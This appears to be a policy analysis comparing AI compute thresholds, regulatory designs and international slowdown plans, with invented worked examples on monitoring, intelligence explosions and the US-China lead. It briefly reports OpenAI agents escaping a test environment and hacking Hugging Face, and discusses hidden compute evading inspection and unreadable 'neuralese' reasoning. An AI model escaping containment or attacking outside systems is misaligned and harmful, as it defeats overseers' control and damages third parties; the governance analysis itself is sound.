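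The disclosure covers one company's releases in one year and does not name the models or give a figure for each. The totals include post-training, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so they are not low merely because Anthropic left out reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 used about 3 × 10^26.

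The usual way of counting also leaves out some compute that improves a model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", whose training isn't counted in the student's total. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers cite an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a teacher trained with 10^27 operations could have a student trained with 3 × 10^25, above the EU line but below California's. If Anthropic counted in the usual way, its totals also leave out the teacher's training.

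One model trained with more than 10^26 operations is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, even if its other models fall below that threshold. But the law requires a public report on capabilities and safety tests only before the release of a frontier model, and most of the 2026 Claude models did not meet the law's definition of one.

McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 compute threshold for leaving a well-known incident outside the law. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That may have had little to do with compute, because the law requires reports only of serious incidents, such as those involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has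 materialised (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). If that was the reason, a lower compute threshold would not have brought the hack within the law.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. Kumar and Manning's intervals suggest that a threshold of 10^25 would cover roughly twice as many models as one of 10^26.

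David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his point that the threshold is about 100 times below the 10^27 operations used to train leading models. The disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, since it showed that some frontier models are less than ten times above the proposed threshold. His concern about small developers is reasonable, but a revenue test like the one in SB 53 would address much of it.

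A more serious problem with 10^25 is how quickly it could go out of date. If a capability needs R operations today and algorithms improve by a factor of a each year, a fixed threshold T covers every new model with that capability for

log(R/T) / log(a) years

Nesov guesses that methods available in 2026 would reproduce Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 operations. If that is right, the 10^26 threshold will soon stop covering new models at that level. A threshold of 10^25 would cover them for another 25 months if algorithms improve 3x a year, or 15 months if they improve 6x. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that a law passed in California next year would by default take effect in January 2028. If algorithms improve 6x a year, the lower threshold would then cover every model at the level of Fable 5.0 for a little over two months.

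### Five designs

The EU and California use fixed thresholds, which stay the same until someone acts to change them. Under a regularly revised threshold, a regulator would have to reset the number on a schedule. California has part of such a process, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

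It is not obvious whether a regulator should raise or lower the compute threshold. Epoch AI suggests raising it over time because otherwise too many models will qualify. Anthropic wants to lower it because too many capable models fall below it. A regulator who wants a steady workload should raise the threshold as the largest training run grows, while one who wants to keep covering the same capability should lower it as that capability takes less compute to reach.

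A relative threshold, like Kumar and Manning's, does the first of these automatically. It makes sense if only the newest abilities are dangerous, for instance because defenders have had time to fix the software flaws that last year's models could exploit. But if last year's abilities are still dangerous, the rule stops covering new models that have them just as more developers become able to build such models.

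Lawmakers can also base the trigger on company spending, so that the rules cover every model from a large developer, however much compute it used. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would partly do this. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, its full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies, with independent testing from training through deployment, but neither proposal is law yet.

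The fifth design would cover any model that reached a set score in tests of dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack. This targets the danger directly, but nobody can apply it until there is a model to test.

### A test under three baselines

An invented example shows how the designs compare. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^27 operations today, and the largest training run is exactly that size. Suppose also that developers release 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, in line with Kumar and Manning's median, and another 15 in each tenfold band below that. Capability, measured in effective compute, grows 12x a year under every baseline, but the sources of that growth differ between baselines.

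- **Compute-led:** training compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x.
- **Algorithm-led:** training compute grows 2x and algorithms improve 6x. Algorithms then supply 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale, within the 60% to 80% that *My picture of the present in AI* considers likely.
- **Inference-led:** training compute grows 2x, reinforcement learning makes each training operation 3x as productive, and longer reasoning and better tools add another 2x when people use the model.

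After two years of compute-led growth, the largest run is 1.6 × 10^28 operations, and the capability requires 10^27/3², or 1.1 × 10^26. With algorithm-led growth, the largest run is 4 × 10^27, and the capability requires 10^27/6², or 2.8 × 10^25. In both cases the largest run is 144 times what the capability requires. A factor of 144 spans 2.16 tenfold bands, so developers release about 32 dangerous models a year. The inference-led baseline gives the same number if people run the models with the new tools.

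The fixed threshold in the example is 10^26 or 10^25. The relative threshold is a tenth of the largest run, so it also starts at 10^26. A regulator sets the revised threshold each year at a tenth of the compute that the capability required a year earlier. The spending rule covers companies that train 80% of the dangerous models. The table shows how many of the 32 dangerous models each design covers after two years, with the number of harmless models it also covers in brackets.

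| Design | Compute-led | Algorithm-led | Inference-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 | 32 (1) | 24 (0) | 24 (0) |
| Fixed at 10^25 | 32 (16) | 32 (7) | 32 (7) |
| Revised every year | 32 (8) | 32 (4) | 32 (4) |
| Relative to the largest run | 15 (0) | 15 (0) | 15 (0) |
| Company spending | 26 (all their harmless models) | 26 (all their harmless models) | 26 (all their harmless models) |
| Measured capability | 32 (0) | 32 (0) | 23 to 32 (0) |

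The relative threshold covers the fewest dangerous models under all three baselines, and it ranks below the fixed 10^26 threshold regardless of the numbers chosen. The largest run to date can never shrink, so a relative threshold that starts at 10^26 never falls below that level and never covers a model that the fixed one misses. Likewise, a threshold at 10^25 always covers at least as many models, both dangerous and harmless, as one at 10^26.

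The ranking of the 10^26 compute threshold and the spending rule reverses between baselines. With compute-led growth, the threshold covers all 32 dangerous models and the spending rule covers 26. With algorithm-led growth, the threshold covers 24, because the dangerous capability then takes less than a third of the threshold compute. The spending rule covers more under this baseline if big spenders produce more than 75% of dangerous models, which is the switching value. Their share might fall if efficient methods spread to small companies, and would probably stay high if the leading developers kept their methods secret.

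The revised threshold works well, but only because the regulator leaves a margin. It is set at a tenth of the compute the capability required a year earlier, so it misses nothing as long as algorithms improve by less than 10x in a year. The highest published estimates of algorithmic progress are well above that. The regulator would also have to know the previous year's requirement, and Anthropic's disclosure shows how wrong outside estimates can be. If the regulator's estimate were five times too high, the threshold would be too. With compute-led growth, the threshold can be about 3.3 times too high before it misses any dangerous models, so this error would leave out about three of the 32. With algorithm-led growth, the threshold can be only about 1.7 times too high, and the same error would leave out about seven.

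Assuming they work, capability tests cover every dangerous model under the first two baselines. They are less reliable under inference-led growth, because some of the gains appear only when a model has tools or more time to reason. Testing models without either would identify 23 of the 32 dangerous models, one fewer than the 10^26 threshold covers, while testing with the best available tools would identify all 32 until better tools came out.

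Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers believe OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% more training compute. Reasoning training and longer thinking together raised the score on a set of hard science questions from 48% to 77%, yet a compute threshold would barely distinguish the two models. Reinforcement learning counts towards SB 53's total, so enough of it would eventually push a developer over the threshold, but longer thinking and better tools never would.

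### Burden and predictability

The ranking of the rules by burden changes less across baselines than the ranking by coverage. After two years, the relative threshold covers 15 models under every baseline, the 10^26 line covers 24 to 33, the revised threshold 36 to 40, and the 10^25 line 39 to 48. The gaps between the rules are widest when compute grows fast. The real gaps are probably larger than those in the example, because there are more real models in the lower bands than near the top.

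The last two would not stay in that order for long. The revised line keeps falling, and with algorithm-led growth it drops below 10^25 in the third year. It then covers more models than the fixed line, but by then reaching the capability takes only 4.6 × 10^24 operations, so the fixed line has begun to miss dangerous models.

Spending rules and capability rules impose different kinds of burden. A spending rule also covers harmless models, but a company can write one safety framework for all its models, and small developers are exempt. A capability rule puts heavy duties only on dangerous models, but someone first has to test every model that might be dangerous.

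A fixed threshold is the most predictable design under all three baselines, since a developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts. A rule based on company spending is nearly as predictable. A revised threshold is predictable only until the next revision. This matters more when algorithms improve quickly, because each revision has to be larger. Under a relative threshold, developers would need to know the size of their rivals' largest training runs, which most companies keep secret. A capability rule gives the least notice when gains come from inference, because a new tool could bring a model under the rule months after its release.

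Regulators can combine designs, and Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a first filter. With a filter at 10^25 and capability tests for every model above it, a regulator in the example would test 39 to 48 models a year and place heavy duties on the 32 dangerous ones. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* describes a similar proposal in California's 2025 expert report, which would consider capability, number of users and level of risk as well as compute, and update the thresholds as the technology changes. Regulators would still need to change the filter over time, because in the example 10^25 covers every dangerous model for about 4.2 years with compute-led growth, but for only 2.6 years with algorithm-led growth.

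## Limits on compute against limits on algorithmic research

A regulator can use a filter on training compute to select which models to examine, but developers can still train those models. Governments that want to slow AI itself have to choose what to limit. In the earlier two-option example, limiting whichever was growing faster, compute or algorithms, produced the longer delay. People comparing actual plans argue mostly about hidden chips, leaked algorithms and broken agreements, which that example left out.

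### The plans

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario that Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four other forecasters published in July 2026. In its baseline, superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way) arrives in 2030. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040.

Under the deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries take control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them to licensed data centres that both sides audit. The forecasters expect the tracing to find 98.5% of existing chips. Data centres keep growing, but from about 2030 the deal holds back algorithmic progress. Companies may still study new algorithms, but they have to publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous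 to use. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at systems roughly as capable as the best human experts, and people use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

Plan A* keeps much of this deal but restricts the supply of compute instead. Algorithms keep improving, but more slowly, because researchers have fewer chips. A contributor to the scenario proposed this variant in the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. In *Plan A*, a post on further research, Larsen (2026) grants that a version that limits compute would be easier to enforce.

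Plan S is a halt on all frontier AI progress for at least a few years, and perhaps indefinitely. Its variants differ in what would end the halt, such as reliable lie detectors or progress in making AI safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a draft treaty for such a halt. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer. It would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

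| Plan | Compute | Algorithmic research |
|---|---|---|
| A | Grows, under inspection | Slowed and made public |
| A* | Supply heavily restricted | Continues with fewer chips |
| S, including the draft treaty | Capped or cut | Banned at the frontier |

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stopgap that limits the share of compute companies use to make AI more capable. It estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would gain about a year, which governments could use to set up Plan A or Plan S.

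### Reasons for each limit

Plan A lets compute grow because inspectors can count and guard chips. An algorithm is information, so a secret project can use it as soon as it leaks. Plentiful compute also lets developers use safer designs. A country with enough chips can do without "neuralese", which is reasoning in internal signals that people cannot read, because a large model that reasons in readable text can match a smaller one that reasons in neuralese.

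Plan A rejects a complete halt mainly out of doubt that it would last. In the discussion under *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, by the blogger thezvi, a Plan A co-author puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly weakens by 2040 at about 50%, and gives a secret project only about a 10% chance of building AI that beats top experts by then without detection. If a deal is likely to fail, Plan A's goal is for the world to learn something useful from its AI systems first.

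One supporter of a halt, commenting on the announcement, suggests destroying many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. If the deal then failed, countries would, in the commenter's view, need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, leaving time to negotiate another deal. The commenter also doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. For example, an Indian company might publish a vague paper on a new training dataset, its model might seem slightly smarter, and rivals might copy the method before officials in Washington agree that there has been an advance.

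One respondent concedes that dismantling the chip industry might be at least as good as Plan A, but worries that a secret project with 100,000 advanced chips, in a world otherwise without them, could make steady algorithmic progress and gain far more power than it would under Plan A. The commenter answers that chips mostly fail after about five years and that the project would struggle to replace them.

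This disagreement depends on the political baseline as much as the technical one. The commenter expects the world to become safer and more democratic over the next century, much as Europe has since 1926, and therefore expects a long pause to end with better governments in charge. Someone who expects relations between the great powers to stay as they are would see a longer pause mainly as more time for the deal to collapse.

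Others want to limit research more than Plan A does. One critic would make it a crime to spread knowledge of any algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, because controlling data centres would no longer help once such an algorithm was published. Those replying warn that a ban on sharing research would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. In the discussion under thezvi's post, a defender of Plan A adds that people have tried for years to find radically more efficient designs, which suggests that such designs are hard to find.

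All of these plans presuppose that superintelligence is near. Thezvi accepts that people who do not expect it soon should reject Plan A and similar plans.

### The dry tinder objection

Tom Davidson, who built the takeoff model described earlier, set out the main objection to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Plan A tries to prevent an uncontrolled software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster. But the data centres it allows would make such an explosion much faster if the deal failed. Davidson compares this large overhang of computing power to dry wood stacked near a fire.

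On Davidson's reading of the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 (5²) times as fast as in 2030, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If the deal failed in 2040, the explosion would be 625 (5⁴) times as fast as in 2030 and would take about 14 hours.

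Larsen gives a slightly higher estimate, that ten times less compute makes the explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Across that interval, a year-long explosion would shrink to between two hours and two and a half days in 2040. Applying an estimate for one order of magnitude to four is a stretch, but even two and a half days would leave governments very little time to react.

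The same estimate supports Plan A*, because if more chips greatly speed up research, fewer chips should greatly slow it down. Someone who thinks chips matter little to research has no strong reason to fear the dry tinder or to restrict compute.

The AI Futures Project knew of the problem and proposes mutually assured compute destruction to address it. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within reach of China, and their chips would need regular permission from China to keep running. Chinese data centres would be in Canada under the same arrangement. If one side cheated, the other could shut down or destroy the cheater's chips.

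Davidson doubts that this would work. The cheating country might finish its intelligence explosion, or copy its models elsewhere, before anyone noticed. Its rival might also decide not to strike. The plan needs a country to attack even though it will lose its own data centres in return, whereas under nuclear deterrence each side holds back because it fears retaliation. The attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. Davidson also worries that Plan A would bring China close to the United States in both compute and algorithms, improving China's chances in any later race.

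Davidson would rather begin by freezing the construction of chips and data centres and letting software improve slowly. If that proved too dangerous, countries could build more chips later. Starting with more chips is harder to undo, because few governments would agree to destroy them. But Davidson accepts that progress through compute is probably safer while the deal lasts, and is unsure which approach is better overall.

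How much the "dry tinder" of extra chips matters depends on how dangerous the baseline is. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it faster can hardly make things worse. But if, with no deal, a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was 10%, the extra chips could cause an explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

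A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can reverse the ranking of Plan A and Plan A*. Suppose each deal has a 50% chance of failing. If the deal holds, the remaining risk is 5% under Plan A and 10% under Plan A*, which leaves less compute to spend on safer designs. If it fails, the risk returns to the baseline under Plan A* but rises above it under Plan A because of the dry tinder. Plan A* is then better if the dry tinder adds more than five percentage points to the risk after a failure. That could easily happen with a baseline risk of 10%. If the baseline risk is 99%, Plan A ranks first because the risk can rise by only one more point.

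### How long monitoring stays sufficient

All these plans rely on inspectors watching the large clusters. That works only while a dangerous model needs more compute than someone could use unnoticed. The earlier formula for how long a fixed threshold covers a capability applies here too, with a hidden project's compute in place of the threshold. If a dangerous model takes N operations to train today and the project can perform U, monitoring stays sufficient for

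t = G / log₁₀ a years, where G = log₁₀(N/U)

G is the gap in orders of magnitude, and a is again the factor by which algorithms improve each year.

The next table applies the formula to the range of published estimates for algorithmic progress.

| Gap today | 3x a year | 6x a year | 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three orders of magnitude | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Two orders of magnitude | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |

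The lower row also shows why the draft treaty restricts research as well as compute. The treaty's limit of 10^24 operations is 100 times lower than 10^26. If algorithms kept improving at 6x a year, then after 2.6 years a legal training run could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today.

The gap depends a lot on how many chips inspectors miss. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its rated speed, so 16 of them could perform about 5 × 10^23 in a year. A hidden cluster of 100,000 could perform 3 × 10^27. The difference is 3.8 orders of magnitude, which equals eight years of monitoring at 3x a year and almost five at 6x. If a dangerous model needed 10^27 operations, the larger hidden cluster could already train it.

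Plan A assumes that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. If a dangerous model needs ten times as much compute as those companies had, the project falls short by a factor of 300. Algorithmic progress would close that gap in 5.2 years at 3x a year, or in 3.2 years at 6x. To keep the gap open for a decade, the deal would have to hold the algorithmic progress that reaches a secret project to less than 1.8x a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters calculate that it would take more than a decade before a hidden project could start an intelligence explosion. That estimate therefore depends on the deal slowing algorithmic progress as well as on its inspections.

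A hidden project could also gain from better hardware. If algorithms improved 3x a year and the project spent the same amount each year on chips whose performance per dollar improved 1.3x a year, the gap of three orders of magnitude would close in 5.1 years instead of 6.3. A successful ban on new chips would prevent this gain, and the gap would gradually widen as existing chips failed.

Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 operations. backslashN called this bad news for agreements based on monitoring compute, especially Plan A, which makes algorithms public on the assumption that only monitored clusters can use them. A reply suggests that frontier models need less compute than people thought and that algorithms are easier to improve. Together, these two changes shorten the formula's estimate. Suppose an analyst began with a gap of three orders of magnitude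 and progress of 3x a year. If dangerous models turned out to need a third of the compute and progress was really 6x a year, the estimate would fall from 6.3 years to 3.2. But the disclosure concerns existing models, so it does not show how much compute a more dangerous one would need.

### Whether algorithms depend on compute

In the formula, a hidden project gets the full benefit of every new algorithm. The actual benefit may be smaller if some improvements work well only in large training runs. Separately, a cap on compute will slow research only if researchers need many chips to discover the improvements.

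The best evidence on the benefits of scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the 2025 study that traced most past gains to the transformer. Its researchers retrained older designs with and without particular inventions and extrapolated the results to the largest runs. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the study accounted for a 6,930x efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes that work better at larger scale contributed 2,700x, or about 90% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and the remaining changes contributed only about 2.6x over the eleven years, or 1.09x a year.

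An estimate of about 80 years for how long a gap of three orders of magnitude would last is much too optimistic, because it assumes that a hidden project would benefit only from improvements that work at any scale. A project able to perform 10^23 operations would also gain a great deal from an invention like the transformer. The study's estimate for very small models, a gain of perhaps 20x in ten years, implies that the gap would last 23 years, but a realistic hidden project would train far larger models. Scale dependence therefore keeps monitoring effective for longer than the table above suggests, but nobody knows how much longer.

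*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements found in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that needed substantial resources, the amount of compute doubled every year. Yet about half of the 36 would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The paper concludes that caps on compute alone probably would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

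This is a serious problem for Plan A*. But a count of inventions is a crude measure, because the half that needed more compute may have produced most of the gains. Researchers also knew which small experiments to try partly because others had trained large models, and fewer people would train them under a cap. Still, the finding makes it hard to believe that a cap on compute would stop research altogether.

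Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). In their model, spending on compute also pays for the experiments that improve algorithms. They derive that time horizons grow in proportion to compute from the fact that both compute and METR's time horizons grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If compute grew only as fast as OpenAI projects, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than under the simple trend.

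The weak point is that compute and capability rose together throughout that period, so the data cannot show what happens when compute slows and research continues. The model also assumes that a software-only intelligence explosion cannot happen. Elsewhere, the same line of work attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to algorithms and the rest to compute. If algorithmic gains continued at full speed, a freeze on compute would roughly halve capability growth rather than stop it, as it does in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

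Economists have tried to measure directly how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and their estimates range from hardly at all to quite easily. Plan A* would be very effective if the lowest estimates are right, but if the highest are right, companies could respond to a cap by hiring more people or using AI systems to plan experiments better.

### Can software improve itself on a fixed supply of chips?

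The worst case for a limit on compute is an intelligence explosion that needs no extra chips. Many models test for one with a ratio, usually called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

If r is above one, each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency. AI systems can then do enough extra research to produce the next doubling, and progress accelerates. If r is below one, each improvement is harder to find than the last, and progress slows.

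Scale-dependent algorithms could make estimates of r too high, because past measurements include the benefit of using new algorithms in ever larger runs, while the supply of chips is roughly fixed during a software intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this is a bias and asks how large it is. In one made-up example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match that model, so efficiency seems to have improved 3.3x.

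To remove the bias, the company would use its new methods to train a model with only the 10^25 operations it used in 2025. If its old methods needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the result, the true gain would be 2.5x. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, that their compute grows little in that time, and that the bias is therefore small in practice.

A small bias could still matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, estimates the efficiency ratio at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In the made-up example, the correction lowers growth in efficiency by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale. Applied in full to Tadepalli's ratio, it would reduce the estimate to about 0.8, so there would be no explosion. Davidson wants companies to publish the measurements needed to determine how large the correction is.

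Tadepalli's model adds a second condition, that AI systems become able to do new research tasks quickly enough. Otherwise, the tasks that only people can do hold up everything else. The estimate for this capability ratio is 3.45, well above one, although its interval also extends below one. When Tadepalli drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80%.

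Tadepalli therefore recommends that governments that want to slow AI prioritize limiting efficiency gains. In the central case, a 6% cut in the efficiency ratio, which would slow annual gains from about 2.5x to 2.4x, would be enough to prevent an explosion. But how strict the limit must be depends on the baseline. At the top of Tadepalli's range, where efficiency grows about 7.5x a year, the limit would have to remove more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. At the bottom, where it grows 1.5x, no limit is necessary.

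The recommendation supports Plan A over Plan A* less than it might seem to. The model holds the supply of chips fixed and leaves out the compute researchers need for experiments and training. It compares limits on efficiency with limits on capability, but it cannot show whether restricting chips would work better than either. If experiments need a lot of compute, a cap on chips might be the most practical way to limit efficiency. The model also assumes that AI never becomes better than people at choosing research directions, except by doing the same tasks more cheaply.

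### Where each plan leads

Suppose monitoring starts with a gap of three orders of magnitude. Plan A's rules halve the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress, which the commenter quoted earlier thinks is the most regulators could manage. Plan A* freezes compute, which removes 10% of algorithmic progress if research depends weakly on compute and 80% if it depends strongly. Plan S combines both limits. The table shows how long monitoring would remain sufficient if each agreement held.

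| Algorithmic progress without a deal | Dependence on compute | Plan A | Plan A* | Plan S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | Weak | 12.6 years | 7.0 years | 14 years |
| 3x a year | Strong | 12.6 years | 31 years | 63 years |
| 6x a year | Weak | 7.7 years | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |
| 6x a year | Strong | 7.7 years | 19 years | 39 years |
| 60x a year | Weak | 3.4 years | 1.9 years | 3.7 years |
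| 60x a year | Strong | 3.4 years | 8.4 years | 17 years |

Plan A* outlasts Plan A if freezing compute removes more than half of algorithmic progress. This switching value is the same in every row because the size of the gap and the speed of the trend cancel out. It depends on how well regulators can slow research. If they could remove only a fifth of algorithmic progress, freezing compute would need to remove only slightly more than a fifth for Plan A* to last longer.

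The trend still affects the ranking if the world needs a certain amount of time. Plan A allows about ten years for making superintelligence safe. If progress is 3x a year, its monitoring lasts that long and people also have more capable AI systems to help with the work, so Plan A has a good claim to rank first. Its monitoring can last ten years only if progress is no faster than about 4x a year. At 6x, if research depends strongly on compute, Plan A falls short, but Plan A* lasts long enough without a complete halt. At 60x, only Plan S lasts ten years, and only if research depends strongly on compute. If research depends weakly on compute, no plan lasts ten years at 6x or above, and Plan S comes closest.

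If algorithmic research depends strongly on compute, a large stock of chips would greatly speed up research after the deal collapsed, so Plan A might not deserve first place even at 3x a year. Someone who trusted the deal to last could still prefer Plan A, but someone who shared its authors' estimate of a 50% chance of failure would have reason to choose Plan A*.

An intelligence explosion on fixed compute would change every figure in the table, since algorithmic progress would accelerate instead of continuing at a constant rate. It would weaken Plan A* most, because that plan relies on scarce chips to slow research and leaves the research itself legal.

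Present evidence narrows down the rate of algorithmic progress more than its dependence on compute. The two main estimates by Ho and colleagues are roughly 3x and 6x a year, which makes the rows for 60x less likely. The dependence could be above or below one half, since about half of the 36 catalogued inventions needed little compute, but Whitfill and colleagues' model implies that progress would stop without more compute. A company could test this by giving some research teams far fewer chips for several months and comparing how much each team's algorithms improve.

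## Baselines that respond to the policy

Plans A, A* and S all assume that the United States and China act together. A country that slows its AI companies alone has to predict what its rivals will do, and they may not carry on as before. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, since Chinese projects that don't slow down would otherwise pull ahead. That limit is correct if Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, but if it does, the United States can slow down by more than its lead.

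In an endogenous baseline, the projected behaviour of people and countries outside the policy depends on the policy, whereas a fixed baseline keeps them on their old trend. Their response can strengthen or weaken the policy's effect. For example, a carbon tax can push factories into countries without one, raising those countries' emissions above their trend.

### A leader and a follower

Suppose one country will build a dangerous AI capability in 24 months and a second country will build it in 31. The first country's government wants to delay the capability as long as possible while still building it first. It can cut its companies' pace by a fifth or by a third.

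With a fixed baseline, the follower arrives after 31 months under either policy. The mild cut ranks first because the deep cut lets the follower arrive first. If half of the follower's progress instead comes from copying the leader, the follower's pace falls by a sixth when the leader cuts its pace by a third. The deep cut then ranks first because it causes twice the delay of the mild cut and the leader still arrives first.

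| Leader's policy | Leader arrives | Follower arrives, fixed baseline | Follower arrives, half its progress copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 24 months | 31 months | 31 months |
| Cut pace by a fifth | 30 months | 31 months | 34.4 months |
| Cut pace by a third | 36 months | 31 months | 37.2 months |

Let s be the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader, and q the fraction by which the leader cuts its pace. The leader then loses (1 − s) × q months of lead for every month of the policy. The deep cut is better if s is above about 42%.

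A leader who is L months ahead can give up L/(1 − s) months of progress before the follower draws level, so a seven-month lead allows 14 months if s is one half. Copying alone cannot take the follower past the leader. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares China to a water-skier, who can at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

### How far behind China would be on its own

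ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, applied similar reasoning to the two countries in December 2026. It describes Chinese companies as "drafting", like cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. The companies distil American models, buy datasets and training environments after prices have fallen, and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. They also gain some knowledge through theft or gossip.

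ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models trail by six to seven months, and would trail by 13 to 14 if their developers could not benefit from following the leaders. The first figure is based on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which shows an average gap of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Estimates for 2026 vary. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap for China's best downloadable models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that curbs on chip rental and distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

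The second figure is based on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP estimated that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and that this advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. From scarce evidence, including distillation experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model, it estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

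80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes the benefit of distillation as equivalent to four times as many chips. That fits if every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months of the 13-month gap, and a fourfold increase closes half of it.

IFP's 13-month figure depends on the assumed trend. If training compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x, effective compute grows 12x a year, and a 16-fold advantage equals a lead of log 16 / log 12 years, or 13.4 months. If algorithms improve 6x a year instead, the same advantage equals a lead of 10.5 months.

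The evidence for the other 6.5 months is weaker. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But DeepSeek had full access to the stronger model's reasoning, which a company copying Claude usually lacks. The same article quotes Saif Khan's estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation. That may not be independent support, because Khan worked at IFP earlier in the year.

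The usual measure of the gap between US and Chinese models would also be slow to reflect a US slowdown. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that "months behind" typically means how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, rather than how long the follower needs to reach the leader's. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind, and American companies halve their pace today while Chinese companies keep theirs. In seven months, Chinese models reach today's American level, so the measured gap is still seven months. But American models have made only 3.5 months' worth of progress at the old pace, so their real lead has halved.

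### Input limits and release delays

ChinaTalk compares release delays for safety testing with input limits, which restrict what companies use to build AI, such as compute or automated research.

An input limit reduces a lead less than it might seem to, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. At IFP's rate, American companies would lose about three months of their lead if they gave up half their compute. Giving up three quarters would lose them 6.5 months, nearly the whole lead, if Chinese companies kept their old pace.

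The effect of a release delay depends even more on how China responds. If American companies hold back models for an extra six months, Chinese companies go about six months without new American models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries' public models may hardly change.

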